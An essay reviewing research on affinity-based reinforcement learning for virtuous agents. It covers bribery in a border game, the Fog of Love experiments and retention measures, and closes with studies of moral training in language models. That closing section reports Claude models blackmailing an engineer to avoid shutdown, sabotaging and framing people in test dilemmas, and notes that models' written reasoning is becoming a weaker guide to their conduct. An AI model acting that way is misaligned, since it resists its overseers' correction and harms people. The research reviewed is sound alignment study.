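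The formula fairly describes the early stage of moral education but has nothing that corresponds to the later stage. A child who copies an honest parent eventually understands why the parent was honest, and can then be honest in the parent's absence. The agent's prior contains frequencies but no reasons, and the agent never stops depending on it. If the designer sets λ to 0 and continues training, the best policy in the illustration is to accept every bribe. Vishwanath and Omlin acknowledge that present-day AI cannot reflect on whether it is using its virtues properly, and they leave that reflection to its makers.

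Vishwanath and colleagues also liken the agent's balance between prior and reward to the golden mean. The comparison fails because Aristotle's mean lies between two faults, whereas the agent's balance lies between the virtuous pattern itself and whatever earns the most reward. If the prior already represents the right amount of honesty, any move toward the reward takes the agent away from the mean.

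The prior might instead represent the mean by itself, but a fixed frequency does this poorly. Suppose two rescue robots each enter half of all burning buildings. One enters when it has a good chance of saving someone, and the other enters only when the roof is about to collapse. Only the first is brave, even though their frequencies are the same. More detailed states would distinguish the robots, but within each state, a robot following a fixed frequency would still treat identical cases differently at random. As the states become more detailed, the sensible probabilities move toward 0 or 1, and the prior becomes a set of rules. Frequencies make more sense for actions that come in degrees, such as how much of a day's pay to give away, where a prior could set the amount directly.

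### Checking the agent's reasons

Vishwanath and colleagues list several ways to examine why a trained agent chose as it did.

A causal model maps how actions change the game and lead to reward. Comparing the chain of events it shows for each choice can answer both "why did you accept?" and "why didn't you refuse?" In the border game, one chain might run from a bribe to extra money, then to heating, then to a relative's survival. According to Maree, the method assumes a limited number of distinct states and actions, and its full explanations can become too long to follow.

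Reward decomposition compares how much each part of the reward, such as wages, fines or the family's health, contributes to a choice. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models*, object that comparing immediate rewards ignores what happens later. The version Vishwanath and colleagues describe avoids this problem by splitting the agent's estimates of long-run reward.

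Causal models and reward decomposition both explain choices by the reward they lead to, but in this design the penalty is supposed to produce the virtuous choices. If an agent refuses a profitable bribe because of its prior, either method would show that accepting would have earned more reward, which doesn't explain the refusal. A developer could add the penalty to the comparison. The explanation would then be that refusing matched the prior, which is correct but doesn't explain why bribery is wrong.

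Reward redistribution takes a reward that arrives late, such as the day's salary or the family's survival at the end, and credits it to the earlier steps that raised the expected total reward. This could pick out the few decisions, among several hundred at the checkpoint, that the outcome depended on. It identifies when the agent earned its reward, but not what the agent was aiming for.

The remaining aid is the prior itself, which anyone can read before training starts. A bank customer can understand "84% stocks, 16% luxury goods" without knowing any machine learning. But the prior did not fully explain even the investment agents' behavior. Several of them moved from riskier assets to safer ones as the portfolio aged, as human advisers recommend, although neither the reward nor the prior included risk. Maree and Omlin then fitted a Markov model to each agent, which is a table of probabilities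 for moving between simplified states and for the action taken in each. The models reproduced the agents' choices closely and showed that the portfolio's age mattered more than market conditions, but they did not establish why the agents changed strategy when they did.

A prior also records what the designer wanted, which may differ from what the agent does. In the illustration with the squared penalty, the inspector accepts every bribe worth 10 even though its prior is "95% honest".

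## What later experiments found

Vishwanath and Omlin, who wrote the 2022 proposal with three others, later tested parts of it in a version of *Papers, Please*, a pizza-delivery simulation and a two-player game about a couple. The affinity penalty changed how the agents behaved in all three, but the evidence that any agent acquired a virtue is weak.

### The border game and the delivery grid

In the *Papers, Please* experiment, published in 2024, a single agent plays a simplified version of the game in which the officer risks arrest. Vishwanath and Omlin used the penalty to guide the agent toward refusing bribes and feeding the family whenever it could, while still saving money.

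The agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ rose, and at high λ it did so about as often as the prior prescribed. According to Ghasemi and Crowley, this pattern held across different probabilities of arrest. The formula predicts the same pattern, as the earlier bribery illustration showed, so the experiment confirms that training can find the policy it predicts, even in a game with a lot of chance. The experiment does not show whether the agent can tell a case that calls for honesty from one that calls for something else.

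Vishwanath and Omlin later acknowledged that this experiment resolved only one moral dilemma and gave the agent few actions. Ghasemi and Crowley add that the results were sensitive to the combination of λ and prior, and that the agent could not affect the probability of arrest. An officer who took bribes every day would then presumably be no more likely to get caught than one who had just taken a first bribe.

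Vishwanath and Omlin tried state-specific affinities in *Localized Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable State-Specific Decision-Making* (2024). Their agent delivered pizzas on a grid of Manhattan streets and learned different preferences in different regions. This supports the proposed remedy for agents that are honest only on average, since it shows a prior can shape behavior in one kind of state without imposing the same pattern everywhere. But a preference for certain moves in certain districts isn't a virtue, and a program can recognize a location much more easily than a situation that calls for compassion.

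### Two agents in a relationship

The most ambitious test, from June 2026, uses the board game *Fog of Love*, in which two players act out a relationship. Vishwanath and Omlin kept its scoring but dropped its chapters and dramatic elements. Each player has a running score for each of six traits: discipline, curiosity, extraversion, sensitivity, gentleness and sincerity. Each also has private trait goals, such as gentleness +5, and a satisfaction score that measures contentment with the relationship. Both players need to reach a satisfaction score of 30.

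A game lasts 100 randomly generated scenes. In each scene, both agents choose simultaneously from three options, which raise or lower traits and satisfaction. One option might add a point of curiosity, while another adds discipline but lowers gentleness. Satisfaction also depends on whether the agents pick the same option, and it usually rises when they do. An agent can see its partner's current scores but not its partner's goals, so it may have to choose between pursuing its own goals and matching its partner.

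The agents learn by a standard multi-agent method in which each has its own policy network and all share a second network that estimates how good their joint choices are. To add a trait affinity, the program gives a higher prior probability to an option that moves the chosen trait toward its goal, for example 60% against 20% for each of the others. The penalty is the squared difference between the agent's policy and this prior, whereas the 2022 paper suggested KL divergence for state-specific affinities.

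Vishwanath and Omlin measured the share of goals that the agents reached and the average reward in test games:

| What the two agents' priors favored | Success rate, all goals | Success rate, favored goal | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.39 | – | 29.69 |
| All three options equally | 0.57 | – | 34.79 |
| Different option numbers | 0.36 to 0.49 | – | 38.1 to 44.8 |
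| The same option number | 0.52 to 0.69 | – | 15.1 to 31.7 |
| One trait each | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 31.45 to 35.37 |
| Satisfaction (cooperative agents) | 0.65 | 0.95 | −8.02 |

Agents with an affinity for a trait almost always reached their goal for it, while baseline agents did so only 51% to 53% of the time. The cooperative agents improved even more over the baseline on their favored goal, satisfaction, which baseline agents reached only 8% of the time. But this improvement required a λ of 1000, compared with 5 for the trait affinities, and it reduced the agents' reward so much that their average test score fell below zero.

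### Whether the agents learned virtues

Some of the highest overall success rates came from agents whose priors had no moral content. These agents simply favored option 1 or option 2, and because the scenes are random, option 1 might be gentle in one scene and harsh in the next. When both agents favored option 1, they reached 68% of their goals, and when both favored option 2, they reached 69%. No pair with trait affinities did as well, and neither did the cooperative agents.

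These agents did well because they tended to choose the same option. If two agents choose independently and each picks option 1 with probability 0.6 and the other two with probability 0.2 each, they match 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of the time. They would match 33% of the time if they chose evenly, and only 28% if they favored different options. Vishwanath and Omlin also explain the result this way, noting that agents with a common favorite almost always reach the satisfaction goal. The overall success rate therefore mostly measures coordination, which agents can achieve through an arbitrary convention.

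The cooperative agents may have coordinated in a similar way. In Vishwanath and Omlin's worked example, both players see the same three options, so an affinity for satisfaction favors the same option for both, at least until one of them reaches 30. If both choose it, they also earn any bonus the scene gives for matching. The agents could therefore coordinate without either being considerate. Vishwanath and Omlin suggest that agents can infer each other's goals from their choices and use this to make altruistic decisions, but the results don't show that any agent did so.

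The names of the traits are also misleading, because trait goals can be negative. One player in the worked example has a sincerity goal of −4. The program that sets the prior follows the sign of the goal, so an agent with a "sincerity" affinity and a negative goal learns to prefer insincere options, and this counts as success in the near-perfect success rates. The agent learns to move a named number in whichever direction its goal requires, which is useful in the game but is not sincerity.

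Vishwanath and Omlin defend the label with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's account of virtue, in which virtues belong to shared practices. Chess, for instance, requires analytic skill and strategic imagination. They argue that the numbers in *Fog of Love* are virtues in this sense because the game requires players to excel at them. This argument works reasonably well for discipline or curiosity but badly for a sincerity of −4, since MacIntyre held in *After Virtue* that every practice depends on honesty, along with justice and courage.

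The game doesn't test the golden mean either. A trait goal names a particular amount, but a player can exceed it and still succeed, for example by finishing on 5 with a gentleness goal of 4. The affinity switches off when the trait reaches its goal, and nothing pulls the trait back down afterwards. The program also favors the first option that moves the trait the right way, whatever else that option does. If the first gentle option upsets the partner and the next one pleases both players, the prior still favors the first, although an agent with practical wisdom would notice the difference.

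The trait experiments also avoid the hardest problem from *Papers, Please*, which is that the game rewards dishonesty. In *Fog of Love*, agents already receive reward for moving toward their trait goals, so reward and affinity generally favor the same options. The affinity therefore mainly makes the reward easier to learn from, and agents with trait affinities earned slightly more reward than the baseline. The prior that treats all options equally, a common way to stabilize training, raised overall success to 0.57 by itself, and trait affinities added at most another 0.06.

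Only the cooperative agents in this game clearly gave up reward to follow their prior. They reached their trait goals 53% of the time, almost exactly as often as the baseline agents, which were trained only for reward. This suggests that the baseline had learned little about pursuing traits and was easy to beat. Vishwanath and Omlin write that agents trained without affinities failed both to compete and to cooperate.

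The published tables give averages without any measure of spread, but some comparisons in them hint at its size. If scenes are random, it should not matter which option number a pair of agents both favor, yet pairs that favored option 3 reached only 0.52, against 0.68 and 0.69 for the other two options. Swapping the players should not matter either. When player 1 had affinities for all six traits and player 2 had none, the favored traits succeeded 98% of the time and the average test score was 21.54. With the roles reversed, the success rate was 86% and the average score was 38.9. Vishwanath and Omlin attribute the drop to 86% to conflicts between affinities, but the same conflicts were present when player 1 had the affinities.

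Differences of 0.1 or more in these tables may therefore be due to chance, so the comparisons among the better-performing pairs are unreliable, including the lead of the same-option agents over the trait agents. The rise from about 50% to 98% on favored traits is too large and consistent to dismiss as chance. An affinity can make an agent pursue a chosen goal in a complicated, random game, but the experiment gives little reason to call that goal a virtue.

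### Habits that survive a change of incentives

Ghasemi and Crowley published their critique in December 2025, before the *Fog of Love* experiment, and revised it in April 2026. They call affinity-based learning a major step but object that the border game had only one agent and that Vishwanath and Omlin did not report trade-offs between virtues. The *Fog of Love* experiment answers the first objection by using more than one agent. It partly answers the second, because Vishwanath and Omlin ran the cooperative agents at many values of λ and showed that satisfaction rose as reward fell. They left a fuller analysis of trade-offs between the agents to future work.

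Ghasemi and Crowley's more basic demand is that a virtue should last. On their account, a virtuous agent keeps its habits when incentives, partners or surroundings change. The December version of their paper turns this into a measurement. A researcher scores each action from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a virtue, and the average over the situations the agent meets is its trait score, T. The retention ratio is

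ρ = T(after the change) / T(before the change)

In the bribery illustration, with λ = 5 and the squared penalty, the agent refused 85% of bribes worth 1 and 45% of those worth 5. If it first trained on the small bribes and then kept training after they grew, its retention ratio would be 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53. Under the KL penalty, the refusal rates were 94% and 87%, so the ratio would be about 0.93. If the designer removed the penalty and training continued, the ratio would fall to 0 in either case.

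The trait score matters as well as the ratio, because an officer who refuses one bribe in ten before and after the change has a perfect ratio of 1. Rewards affect an agent only while it is learning, so if training has stopped and the researcher changes only the reward, every agent will behave as before and score 1. A fair test would either let the agent keep learning or give it a new incentive it can detect, such as a visibly larger bribe.

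None of these experiments measured retention. The border game used different arrest probabilities, but the reported result concerns the habits agents learned under each one. A test of retention would train an agent under one probability and then move it to another. In the reported tests, the *Fog of Love* agents also played with the partners they had trained with. A change of partner could matter a great deal there, because an agent that does well by always favoring option 1 depends on a partner that favors it too.

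### Moral training in language models

There is more evidence on whether moral training carries over in large language models, though it comes from quite different methods. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's models had behaved badly, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those. Its average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

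Training on responses that also discussed the ethics of the choice brought the rate down to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this data brought it to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues then matched that result with a set about one twenty-eighth the size, made up of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. These conversations looked much less like the test. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate went back up to 19%.

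Direct practice on dilemmas also generalized poorly, improving scores on tests that resembled the practice but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the blackmail test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a researcher who looked only at the blackmail test would have badly overestimated Sonnet 4.5's character.

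These methods have little in common with the 2022 design. Most of the experiments used no reward and trained the model to reproduce written examples. A language model produces open-ended text and has already learned from a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, so its training examples can include reasons, unlike the prior that Vishwanath and colleagues proposed. The experiments therefore didn't test whether the affinity penalty works.

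These experiments bear on the hypothesis that an agent can become virtuous by repeatedly facing moral conflicts. Practice at choosing the right action had much less effect on Claude than examples that explained the choice. This fits Aristotle's view that virtue involves more than often doing the right thing. It doesn't show that Claude acts for the reasons it has learned to give, because the reasoning in these examples was the explanation addressed to the user, not the model's private reasoning.

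Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, yet in one experiment the combination cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Gains from their methods persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar idea. The effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. In realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two teams used different models and documents, which may explain the difference in results, and OpenAI describes its findings as preliminary.

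In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model's written explanations are thus becoming a less reliable guide to whether it did the right thing for the right reasons, so Lindsey's team is putting more work into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.
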